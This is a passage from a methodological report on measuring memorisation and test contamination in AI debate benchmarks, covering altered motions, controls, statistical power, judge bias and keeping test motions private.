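Such errors are easy to count in arithmetic, because software can compute the answer to the original problem and compare it with the model's. In debate, somebody has to read each speech and decide whether it uses an argument that no longer works for the altered motion. A language model could do most of this reading, but it may have learned the same school debate arguments and miss the same problems, so people should check a sample of its decisions.

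### Altered coding tasks

Recent experiments with coding agents provide some of the best evidence that small changes to familiar tasks matter. MaxxBench, a test by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from another test, DeepSWE, and updates the reference solutions and checks to match. Some changes are as small as requiring lowercase filenames.

In November 2026, Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both drops are large, but Kimi still scored higher than DeepSeek on the altered tasks.

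Qin and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models may have overfitted to the test. This could happen through what they call benchleaking, where the test examples themselves enter the training data, or benchmaxxing, where a developer trains a model on similar examples without using the real ones. Lower scores on altered tasks are consistent with either. A debate developer could likewise train a model on thousands of speeches about school rules, none of them about smartphones, and the model might still recite those speeches when the rules change.

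The drop could also mean that the altered tasks are harder. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) describes the original set as 113 newly written tasks with no published solutions. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that the reference solutions for these tasks add an average of 668 lines across seven files. In a program that long, one extra requirement can cause trouble in many places, even for an agent that has never seen the original. Qin and colleagues report no comparison with paraphrased tasks and no check on whether the altered tasks were harder. Their figures show that performance did not fully transfer, but not how much of the loss came from recall.

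*Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, gives more direct evidence. They studied Terminal-Bench, in which agents complete tasks on a computer's command line and hidden checks decide whether they succeeded. According to Qin and colleagues, they found that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that existed only in the hidden checks as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, the newer model kept applying the old rule, much as a debater given the motion about universities might argue the one about schools.

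Qin and colleagues repeated part of this experiment. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated an apparent hidden rule while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When they prompted the models to list their instructions, the figures rose to 34 of 66 and 6 of 66. An automatic judge counted these cases, and some of the rules may have been sensible guesses. For instance, one task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the hidden checks use, but music textbooks also give standard ranges for choir voices.

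Guessing is a much less convincing explanation for what happened after Schaeffer and Räuker's edit, because a model that had guessed a rule from good practice should have abandoned it once the task contradicted it. The same reasoning applies to debate. A model might argue that parents need to reach their children at school because it recalls the argument or because the argument is sensible. If it argues the same about universities, recall becomes a more likely explanation.

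In *Augmenting Evaluation for Code Reasoning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues report a similar pattern in programming problems whose underlying structure they had changed. Performance fell by 31.2% on average, and models often returned to the approach they had memorised for the original problem, which the paper calls "seed-regression". Seed-regression is close to what the carry-over rate would measure in a debate, and it is more informative than the drop in performance alone because it describes how the models went wrong.

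### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of altered test questions, but later researchers have criticised much of it. The team turned 100 questions from the arithmetic test GSM8k into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each and gave them to 25 models. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names.

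In a second experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. They concluded that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

The statistics don't support such a broad conclusion. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model's change in score on the versions with new names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Three did significantly worse and one did significantly better. Across all the models, there was weak evidence of a decline.

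The new questions were also somewhat harder. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, but the template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. The analysis on ICLR Blogposts estimated how larger numbers would affect a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, if it always chose the right steps. The model would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. The difference of 4.5 percentage points is most of the 5.9 points that the model lost in the experiment, although the estimate comes from a single template.

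Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models and confirmed that the altered questions contained larger numbers. Only eight models showed a significant change, and the larger numbers accounted for about half of those cases. The long prompts full of worked examples may also have mattered, since the effect disappeared for five of the eight when the examples were formatted differently. They concluded that only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. They did not test the leading commercial models, so the results are better evidence about the original study than about current AI.

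The finding that irrelevant clauses lower models' scores has also not held up with newer models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions, so one language model wrote new irrelevant clauses and another checked them. Only 117 of the 945 clauses passed as irrelevant. The models' scores dropped about as much as in the original study on the full set, but by no more than two percentage points on the 117, which could be chance. Many of the rejected clauses were ambiguous. For example, if a question mentions that some of a player's baskets were later reclassified as worth fewer points, a sensible solver may well adjust the total.

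The two models that checked whether the clauses mattered to school arithmetic problems often disagreed. One kept 12% of the clauses and the other kept 36%, and their agreement score was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Relevance is even more open to dispute in debate, so people labelling arguments about smartphones will sometimes disagree too. If only one person labels the arguments, the carry-over rate could partly measure that person's opinions.

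New numbers in a GSM-Symbolic question leave the method unchanged, so a model that has memorised the method should still succeed. In this respect the questions resemble paraphrases with harder arithmetic. A good edit to a motion, by contrast, changes which arguments work, so a model can recall the old arguments perfectly and still go wrong. This makes the edit a better test of recall, provided that the tester labels the arguments well.

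### Other explanations for a drop

Suppose a model wins 60% of its debates against a fixed opponent on the original smartphone motion and 52% on the university version. The model may have memorised the school debate, or the university motion may simply be harder to argue. The university motion is probably also less balanced, because it is difficult to answer the opposition's argument that universities have no business confiscating adults' property. As with any lopsided motion, this would move the better model's win rate towards 50%, even if it had memorised nothing.

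The carry-over rate partly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who wins. But a harder motion could still raise the rate, since a model that can't find a good argument may use a bad one to fill the time. A model may also overlook the edit. If the altered motion is about universities and the model writes a competent speech about phones in education that doesn't account for students being adults, the cause might be carelessness and have little to do with memory.

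A model can also reuse an old argument correctly through good reasoning. Some university students have children, so a speaker might argue that a nursery needs to be able to reach a student whose child is ill. This is the old argument about parents and children with the roles exchanged, and it works. A reader searching for the words "parents" and "emergency" would count it as carry-over, but a debate test should reward this kind of adaptation. A speech that explains how an argument still applies after the edit should therefore not count as carry-over.

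Evidence from AI agents also suggests that reusing old lessons usually helps, but is risky when a new task only looks like an old one. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes a system that stores lessons from earlier tasks, with notes on when each lesson applies. In one set of 120 formal verification tasks, which involve proving that something is correct, the memory helped agents solve 17 tasks they had failed without it, but made them fail 11 they had previously solved. On tasks that only looked like earlier ones, the rate of harmful reuse was 11.8% with the notes and 34.2% without them. The notes mattered much less on ordinary tasks, where the two rates were 4.2% and 6.1%.

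These agents used written notes, which a developer can inspect, rather than memories from training, so the comparison is loose. Still, altered motions are deliberately made to look like familiar ones, so they will probably reveal more misplaced recall than ordinary motions would. A carry-over rate of 40% therefore does not mean that a model goes wrong in 40% of its speeches elsewhere.

A low carry-over rate can have several explanations, because the rate counts only recalled arguments that no longer fit the motion. The model might have reasoned carefully about universities, or it might have recalled arguments about phones in lectures. It might also have used only the arguments that still apply, such as the one about distraction, and said nothing specific to universities.

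### Controls

Testers can separate some of these explanations by running three kinds of control: paraphrases, equal edits to unfamiliar motions, and debates between people.

Paraphrases show how much wording alone affects a model's performance. The tester runs the original motion, a paraphrase and the altered version against the same opponent. If the model does equally badly on the paraphrase and the altered version, the change in substance probably isn't the cause. The model may be sensitive to wording, or it may recall memorised arguments only when it sees the original sentence. If it does well on the paraphrase and badly on the altered version, the change in substance matters, but the tester still doesn't know whether the model did worse because it couldn't rely on recall or because the altered motion is harder.

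*Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that analyse software to work out how it functions, renamed challenges and reworded their descriptions by hand without changing the tasks. Solve rates changed by no more than five percentage points for any model on one set of challenges, picoCTF, but dropped on another, NYU-CTF. However, each model attempted only the reworded versions of challenges it had already solved, and a model that solves a challenge by luck may fail it the next time even if the wording stays the same. Debate testers should therefore include every motion, whether or not the model won on the original, and rerun some originals unchanged to see how much results vary by chance.

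Making equal edits to unfamiliar motions helps testers distinguish errors caused by recall from those caused by difficulty or carelessness. A tester might use the new motion about giving every adult the right to close one street to cars for a day each year. Models first debate the unedited motion, and the tester notes their most common arguments. The tester then changes "every adult" to "every company" and labels the arguments as before. One argument that now fails is that ordinary people would gain some control over their own streets. Nobody has published speeches on the street motion, so a model that still uses this argument has probably overlooked the edit or failed to think it through.

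Suppose, again with invented figures, that model A's carry-over rate is 40% on the university motion and 15% on the edited street motion. The 15% is a rough estimate of how often A makes such mistakes without a memorised debate. Recall might explain the other 25 percentage points, or more, since A has learned arguments about car-free days and could be recalling some of those on the street motion. If both rates were 40%, the tester would have little reason to attribute the mistakes to memory of the smartphone debate.

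The comparison is fair only if the two edits disrupt the arguments about equally, which is difficult to judge. Changing schools to universities might affect half the arguments, while changing adults to companies might affect nearly all of them. A tester can reduce the problem by choosing edits that make the same number of arguments fail and by using many pairs of motions, so that one odd pair doesn't decide the result.

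To check difficulty and balance, the tester has different groups of experienced debaters argue the original and altered versions, with the usual 15 minutes of preparation. Debaters who argued both could reuse arguments from the first debate in the second. If the side for a ban wins half the debates about schools but only a quarter of those about universities, the edit has made the motion lopsided. The tester could then change the university motion, perhaps by limiting the ban to lectures, and try again.

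Testing people on the altered motion can also show how natural it is to carry over an old argument. Many debaters have argued about phones in schools, and some will reuse those speeches, so a human error rate of 20% could reflect recall as well as carelessness. If experienced debaters read the same information sheet and make the mistake as often as a model does, the tester should check whether the edit was clear before concluding anything about the model's memory.

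These controls multiply the number of debates, so a tester with a small budget should probably alter fewer motions and run the controls on each. Like new motions, altered ones need replacing once they are public, but the tester can make a replacement by editing the same familiar motion differently.

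## Measuring how much of a debate score is recall

Testers have to measure both whether a model has learned material about the motions and how much that material raises its score. They need both measurements because a model may be able to recite a list of motions and gain nothing from it, or may gain a good deal from speeches it cannot recite. Direct memory tests can show only whether the model has learned the material. Measuring the gain requires a comparison, usually between familiar and new motions, and most debate tests are too small to make that comparison precisely.

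### The continuation test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a direct test of memory that Qin and colleagues ran on four base models. A base model has learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. The researchers show the model a few solved examples and one question from a test, and switch off the settings that would normally stop it after its answer. Base models then tend to write more questions in the same format. The researchers check whether these are real questions from the same test, ignoring any that were in the prompt.

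Under their strict matching rule, an item counts as leaked only if the model writes out the complete question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer together. Differences in spacing and capital letters don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count. For programming problems, the model must reproduce the test's own solution, so a different program that works doesn't count.

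The researchers used 20 tests, including HumanEval (164 short programming problems) and OpenBookQA (school science questions). They also recalculated each model's average score with every leaked item marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8k leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
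| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |

ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, falls from first place to last. Its output is hard to explain without exposure to the tests, because after answering one HumanEval problem it wrote out the next four in order, including a misspelling of "example" in the original. The adjusted average is a harsh correction, since a model could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, but it also leaves in any leaked items that the detection test missed.

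The strict rule can miss many leaked questions. HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval questions but can have different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the reference solution. The rule can also produce false alarms. For all four models, between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande appeared to have leaked, because a model given one of its paired sentences can easily write the other.

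### Continuing a list of motions

Lists of motions suit this test because tournaments and benchmarks often publish them in a fixed order. A tester could give a base model the first five motions from a public list, let it continue, and compare its output with the rest of the list.

Some matches would be much stronger evidence of recall than others. A model is unlikely to produce the motion about Bulgaria nationalising the Lukoil Neftochim refinery by chance, but it could easily guess "This house would ban zoos". To estimate how often guesses succeed, the tester can write a second list in the same style and never publish it. If the model matches 12 of 40 motions on the public list and one of 40 on the unpublished list, it has very probably learned the public list.

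A motion has no reference answer, so a model that reproduces one shows only that it has learned the motion's wording. The tester can check for memorised arguments by giving the model the opening of a published speech and seeing whether it continues with the same points in the same order. Because the model may reword those points, counting unusual examples and figures from the speech would work better than counting exact matches. The tester should also try speeches published after the model's training cutoff, because a model will sometimes reach the same argument as a human speaker without having seen the speech.

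Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches does not show that the training data was clean. The model may have learned the motions from separate pages, in which case the published order would not prompt it to recite them. It may have learned the arguments without the exact words, or it may need a different prompt. Many commercial models are also available only as assistants trained to answer and stop, so they are less likely to continue a list even if they have memorised it.

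A positive result doesn't show how much the model gained either. The tester can drop the leaked motions and see whether the ranking changes. Marking them as losses, by analogy with the adjusted scores above, wouldn't make sense, because it would give a win to an opponent that may have memorised the same motions.

### Training a model on the test and then having it debate

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, measured the effect of contamination on debate results more directly. They took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and removed the wrong options. In each debate, one model defended the official answer, while the other was told that this answer was incorrect and asked for an alternative. The judge didn't know which answer was official, and could name a winner or ask for another round. Debates lasted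 two to five rounds, and the defender won if the judge hadn't chosen by the end. Each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping roles.

The researchers then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the test. Its accuracy on the 50 questions rose from 50% to 82%, but it won only 46% of its debates against the original model. It won 48% when defending the official answer and 44% when challenging it.

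With 100 debates, two on each of 50 questions, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 56%. This rules out a gain in debate anywhere near as large as the gain in accuracy. It doesn't establish that training made the model worse, because two identical models would quite often produce a result at least this far from 50%.

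Cao and Zhao also had both versions debate a stronger model, DeepSeek V3. The original won 17% of these debates and the trained copy won 16%. When challenging the official answer, the original won 12% and the copy won 6%, which Cao and Zhao call a substantial drop. With 50 debates for each version, that is six wins against three, so the difference could easily be chance.

They interpret the results as evidence that debate exposes memorisation. But memorising an answer is very different from memorising arguments for or against it, and the paper describes the training text only as the test set, without specifying whether it included explanations. If it contained just questions and answers, the trained model learned only what both debaters receive in their instructions anyway. Having memorised the official answer might even have hurt the model's performance when it had to argue that the answer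 was wrong. A model that had memorised how to attack and defend each answer could have done much better.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that knowing the answers does little to help a model debate questions like these. It is much weaker evidence about motions, for which contaminated training data might include whole speeches, as well as the usual objections and the replies to them.

### Measuring the effect of exposure

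*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) has a better design for measuring what a model gains from exposure. Singh created 2,048 small programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task offers four values, and nothing in the task reveals which is correct, so a model that hasn't learned the answer scores about 25% by guessing.

For each model and language, Singh trained two copies, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Only one copy had therefore learned the answer to any given task, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not explain the results. Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points across two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B.

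Changing the tasks did not remove the effect. It was between 3.21 and 10.31 points after Singh reworded the tasks, and between 2.80 and 5.60 points after changes to the names of tables or data fields. However, the training was artificially intense, repeating each answer 64 times. The models also had to choose one of four values rather than write an argument.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, found a much more fragile effect. They trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Up to about ten copies barely changed how many problems the models solved. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies and were nearly perfect with the most copies. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains disappeared.

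Long solutions and random word choice also weakened recall. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for those trained on ten or fewer. Length matters because each word is another chance to make a mistake. A model with a 99% chance of reproducing each word of a memorised text has a 37% chance of getting through 100 words without a mistake, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the most heavily contaminated models could avoid this problem because they became more certain of each word as they went on.

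The two studies probably got different results because their models learned different things. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had at most 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and could solve almost no MATH problems without contamination. They had memorised sequences of words, which they could not use once a problem was reworded. Singh's models were larger and had learned a short fact, which they could use however the task was worded.

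Recall in debate seems closer to the effect Singh measured. Few models will recite a seven-minute speech word for word, but it may be enough to recall that a phone ban worked badly in a particular city, or that a certain reply usually defeats the argument about emergencies.

The effect of contamination can also depend on how much of a test leaks. In *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a study of computer-security research, adding 20% of the test data to a model's training raised its F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The score rose almost in proportion to the amount leaked, unlike the sudden rise on MATH. Debate testers can't assume that either pattern applies to speeches.

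Testers could measure the effect of recall by combining the debate and programming designs. They would take 100 motions that an open model has probably never seen and write several speeches on each. One copy of the model would train on the speeches for 50 of the motions, and another copy on the speeches for the other 50. The copies would then debate each other on all 100 motions, swapping sides, so that exactly one debater had trained on speeches about each motion. If that debater won 60% of the time, training on the speeches would have raised its win rate by about ten percentage points from the 50% expected against an otherwise similar opponent.

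### Separating familiarity from skill

Most testers can't control what went into a model's training data, so they have to compare results on familiar and new motions. They can do this by adding two terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

logit P(i beats j on m) = θᵢ − θⱼ + (δᵢ − δⱼ)Fₘ + sₘ

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 for a 50% chance, about 0.4 for 60% and about 0.85 for 70%. The other symbols are:

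- θ (theta) is a debater's skill, which equals the logarithm of its Bradley–Terry strength
- δ (delta) is how much a debater gains when a motion is familiar
- Fₘ is 1 if motion m is familiar and 0 if it is new
- sₘ is the advantage of the side that debater i has been assigned on the motion, and changes sign when the debaters swap sides.

Suppose that model A beats model B in 55% of debates on new motions and 65% on familiar ones, and that both sets are evenly balanced. The logits of these win rates are 0.20 and 0.62, so A is 0.20 ahead in skill and gains 0.42 more than B from familiarity.

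The estimate gives only the difference between the two models' gains. A might gain 0.42 and B nothing, or A might gain 1.42 and B 1.00. Both possibilities predict the same results, because adding the same amount to both values of δ leaves their difference unchanged. If the two models had learned the same material and gained equally from it, A would win 55% of debates on both sets, and the tester would see no sign of recall. Adding more models doesn't help if they have all learned the same debates.

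To estimate a model's total gain, the tester needs an opponent that is known to be uncontaminated and so has a δ of zero. One candidate is a model trained before the motions became public, like the two older models used as controls for GSM1k. Another is an open model whose developer has released all its training data, so the tester can search the data. The carry-over rate for altered motions can also reveal shared recall.

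An older opponent will often be much weaker. If the newer model wins 95% of their debates, the tester needs about five times as many debates to estimate the logit of its win rate as precisely as for an even match. The older model has probably also learned the stock arguments on most topics, even if it has never seen the motions, so comparing the two models won't show how much both gain from those arguments.

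Stock arguments cause the same problem on new motions. If they help a model as much on new motions as on familiar ones, the gain is included in θ and mistaken for skill. Because δ measures only the additional benefit of familiarity, it will tend to understate recall when debates on the new motions rely heavily on stock arguments.

The model also assumes that a given difference in skill matters equally on both sets of motions. If the new motions are more lopsided or harder to judge, the better debater's lead will shrink, which could look like a loss of memorised material, so testers need to match the two sets first. Swapping sides doesn't fully solve the problem. On a motion that one side wins 70% of the time, a debater with a 60% chance of winning on an even motion would win about 58% of debates, averaged over both sides.

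### How many motions a test needs

Suppose a tester compares a model's win rate on familiar motions with its win rate on the same number of new ones, using one independent result for each motion. If both win rates are near 50%, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is:

detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ motions in each set)

"Reliably" here means that the test would detect a real gap of this size four times in five (80% power). The figure of 2.8 also reflects a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists.

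| Motions in each set | Detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 200 | 14 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |

With 50 motions in each set, a test would often fail to detect a drop in a model's win rate from 60% on familiar motions to 40% on new ones. Even with a new motion for each of the 683 topics in the LLM Debate Benchmark, a tester could reliably detect only gaps of about 7.6 percentage points or more.

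Many published debate results have wide margins of error for the same reason. The 51.2% win rate that Belluzzo and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1 405B came from 100 debates, so it could be off by as much as ten points either way. Using five raters per debate reduces the error from judging but doesn't increase the number of independent debates.

Repeating debates on the same motion helps less than adding motions. A model that has learned one excellent argument about zoos may use it every time it debates them. If the correlation between results on the same motion is 0.2, ten debates on one motion provide about as much information as 3.6 debates on different motions. A tester with money for 1,000 debates should usually prefer debating 500 motions once from each side to debating 50 motions ten times from each side, although writing 500 good motions may cost more than running the debates.

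### What pairing saves

Testers can reduce these numbers by pairing results that share some random variation. For example, on motions that one side wins 70% of the time, swapping sides reduces the variance of the average result by 16% compared with assigning sides at random. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the tester needs 16% fewer debates for the same precision. Swapping sides doesn't reduce the number of debates needed when the motions are perfectly even.

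A tester can also pair each familiar motion with an altered version or a similar new motion. The number of pairs needed is the number in the table times one minus the correlation between results on the two motions. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a five-point gap would take about 780 pairs, instead of 1,570 motions in each set.

The correlation may well be much lower than that, because the result of a single debate between well-matched models is largely random. Suppose both motions in a pair favour the same side, which wins 70% of debates on each, and the model argues the same side both times. If nothing else links the results, their correlation is only 0.16, and the tester still needs about 1,320 pairs. More lopsided motions would raise the correlation but make any effect of recall harder to see.

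Having two specially trained copies debate each other reduces the number of debates needed by much more. The tester only has to check whether the exposed copy wins more than half the time, rather than subtract one uncertain win rate from another. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 780 independent debates, compared with about 3,140 across the two sets in the ordinary comparison. This works only for models the tester can train, which excludes most leading commercial ones.

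*LeakScale* shows how precise such comparisons can be when tasks are easy to run many times. Singh had each copy attempt each task 16 times, and compared the copies on the same 1,024 tasks in each language. For the smallest effect, 3.22 points, the margin of error was less than half a point. It would have been almost four points if Singh had used one attempt per task and compared 1,024 tasks with the answer learned against 1,024 different tasks without it. A debate tester could not easily run enough debates to match this precision.

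### Comparing several versions of a motion

Another statistical mistake can make models look sensitive to changes that have no effect. A tester might run six versions of a motion (the original, two paraphrases and three edits) and record the gap between the highest and lowest win rates. To estimate how much results vary by chance, the tester might then run the original twice and compare the two win rates. The gap across the six versions will usually be larger even if the changes make no difference, because six results are more likely than two to include an unusually high or low one.

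Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, calculated the size of this error. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents make different decisions about otherwise identical people whose names suggest different races and genders. With six variants, the expected spread is 2.25 times the expected difference between two runs if the scores are normally distributed. An earlier draft of their paper treated a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of a substantial disparity, although chance alone would produce almost all of it.

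Suppose each version of a debate motion gets 50 independent debates and the model's true win rate is always 50%. Two runs of the same version will differ by about 8 percentage points on average, while the highest and lowest of six versions will differ by about 18. A tester who compared these two figures might wrongly conclude that the model depended heavily on the original wording.

The ratio is different when each version gets just one debate, scored as a win or a loss. If the model has a 50% chance of winning each debate, the six results will include at least one win and one loss 97% of the time. Two results will differ 50% of the time, so the ratio is 1.94. If the model has a 10% chance of winning, the ratio rises to 2.60.

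The simplest correction is to run the original motion six times as well and compare one six-way spread with the other. If the tester has many motions, each with the same six kinds of version, Morla and colleagues' randomisation test is probably better:

1. Calculate the model's average result for each kind of version across all the motions, and find the gap between the highest and lowest averages.
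2. Shuffle the six labels separately within each motion, so that a result from an actor edit might now count as one from a paraphrase.
3. Calculate the gap again, and repeat the shuffling several thousand times.
4. Find how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

If only 1% of the shuffled gaps are that large, the kind of version probably affects the results. The shuffling has to stay within each motion because some motions are harder than others. The test also has to use averages across motions, because rearranging six results within one motion can't change the gap between its highest and lowest.

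Even a clear result doesn't prove recall, because one kind of version might simply be harder.

### Judge error

The calculations so far treat every verdict as correct. A debate has no answer key, but a tester can define the correct verdict as the one most of a large group of careful judges would give. By that standard, a single judge will sometimes be wrong, and random errors move every win rate towards 50%.

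If a judge names the wrong winner 20% of the time, a model that should win 60% of its debates will win 56%. A ten-point gap in win rate between familiar and new motions shrinks to six points, and the tester needs about 2.8 times as many debates to detect it. Taking the majority verdict of three such judges reduces the error rate to about 10%, but only if their mistakes are independent. Judge models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

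In the LLM Debate Benchmark, agreement among judges is 0.58 overall and 0.85 on clear wins. Judges therefore disagree mostly about close debates, where a couple of recalled arguments could easily decide the result. Counting only clear wins would leave fewer debates and might favour recall, because a model reciting a polished case may get more clear wins than one working out a less familiar argument during the debate.

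Judging errors that favour one kind of argument are worse than random ones because running more debates won't average them out. A judge model may have learned from the same published debates as the debaters, including which arguments usually won. When it reads a familiar argument about phones distracting pupils, it may fill in an explanation that the speaker left out. It may also rate an unfamiliar argument lower because the steps are new to it. A debater that relied on recall could then beat one that reasoned better.

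In the comparison model, this bias would increase δ for the debater that used more familiar arguments. The tester would correctly detect a benefit from familiarity, but could not tell whether the debater had argued better or the judge had been too generous. If both debaters used equally familiar arguments, the bias would cancel out.

There is little direct evidence about whether judges do this. Cao and Zhao ran the same small tournament with seven different judges, including the Llama model they had trained on the test. The Llama model ranked the four debaters in the same order as five of the other judges, but did not separate them very well. It gave the top two 169 and 167 wins out of 300 debates each, while GPT-4o gave them 215 and 191.

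This is only weak evidence that contaminated judges are safe for debates about motions. The trained judge had learned the test, not arguments about its questions. Swapping roles would have largely cancelled any bias towards the side defending an official answer the judge remembered, because every debater defended that answer equally often. But it can't cancel a preference for a debater that uses familiar arguments on both sides.

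A tester can look for such a preference by giving the same transcripts to two judge models, one trained before the motions became public and one trained afterwards. If the newer judge favours a particular debater more than the older judge does on familiar motions, but not on new ones, familiarity is a likely cause, although the newer judge may also differ in other ways.

A more direct test is to edit the speeches. The tester finds a stock argument that a speaker has explained properly, then deletes the explanation and leaves only the claim. The tester does the same to an unfamiliar argument that matters about as much to its debate, then asks the judge to decide both debates again. If these deletions change far fewer verdicts for stock arguments than for unfamiliar ones, the judge is probably filling in the missing reasoning from memory. People should judge the edited debates too, since experienced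 debaters have also heard the stock arguments many times.

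## Keeping motions private and controlling their release

New and altered motions lose much of their value once developers can train on them. Maintainers can keep a motion in use for longer by keeping its text private. However, *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five types of contamination and argues that a private test set prevents only the direct type, in which the test item itself enters the training data. A model can still learn an item's sources, later news about it or the general pattern of such items, and it may find answers during the test. Privacy therefore doesn't stop a model from relying on stock arguments.

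### From first draft to publication

People draft and check private motions like any other new motions, but the usual checks can leak the text. Typing a full motion into a search engine, for example, gives it to the company that runs the engine. Testers can instead search for fragments, or search a downloaded collection of web text.

The tester then divides the finished motions at random, perhaps publishing 100 as a sample, using 200 for scoring and keeping 100 in reserve. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, has the same three parts: a public validation set, a test set that is never published, and 672 of the 1,670 questions held back to replace the test set if it leaks. Random division makes the public sample representative of the private motions. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, instead publishes examples that its maintainers wrote but never used in the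 live test. This exposes no scored items, but the examples may be less typical if the maintainers had reasons for leaving them out.

The private motions should stay in one encrypted store that only named people can open and that logs each access. Drafters need to see only their own motions, and limiting them to those prevents any one drafter from leaking the whole set. If a motion does leak, the maintainers will also have a short list of people to ask.

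Maintainers run the scored debates themselves and release only overall results. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, works this way. Software generates its 1,200 test items from a secret key, which never appears in item names, run records or logs. If the items leak, the maintainers can use a new key to generate a new test. A debate tester could similarly generate new figures for invented cases, such as water and employment figures for Ostrel. However, anyone who had seen one version would already know most of the arguments in the next.

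Every six months, the tester might retire the 50 oldest motions, publish them with their transcripts and bring in 50 from the reserve. The 150 that remain help keep old and new ratings comparable. Later models can learn from the published transcripts, so the tester should also retire any reserve motion on the same subject as a published one, such as a second motion about closing streets to cars.

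### What else can give a motion away

Withholding the motion achieves little if the maintainers publish the debates. An opening speech usually restates the motion, and a reader could work it out from the arguments even if that sentence were removed. The LLM Debate Benchmark publishes its transcripts, so it cannot keep its topics private.

Judges' reasons can reveal nearly as much. "The opposition showed that ambulances could not reach people on closed streets" reveals the subject and one of the best arguments. The label "Bulgaria, energy, nationalisation" in a results table would almost identify the refinery motion. Maintainers can use broad labels such as "economics", put at least 20 motions under each, and avoid publishing results for individual motions. They also have to check file names, error reports and notes from anyone who took part in trial debates for similar clues. *M-GATE*'s maintainers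 similarly withhold the intended meanings of test sentences and the scoring notes.

A developer whose model lost may reasonably ask why. The maintainers can provide transcripts and judges' reasons from the public sample, which should show the same weaknesses if the random division worked.

### Grades of release

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends encrypting test files in a password-protected archive and publishing the password beside it. Researchers can then open the archive in seconds, while crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, copy only unreadable data. Ordinary compression is not enough, because some collection systems unpack compressed files.

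Encryption is one of several grades of release:

| Release | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Open text | Nobody | Crawlers or anyone who wants the motions |
| Encrypted file with a published password | Crawlers | People who open the file and repost or train on the text |
| Gated download, which requires an approved account | Crawlers and anonymous users | Approved users who repost or train on the text |
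| Licence terms against training or unencrypted copies | Careless reuse by people who respect licences | People who ignore the terms |
| Scoring by the maintainer alone | Developers and the public from reading the motions | Leaks by staff or through services that run the debates |

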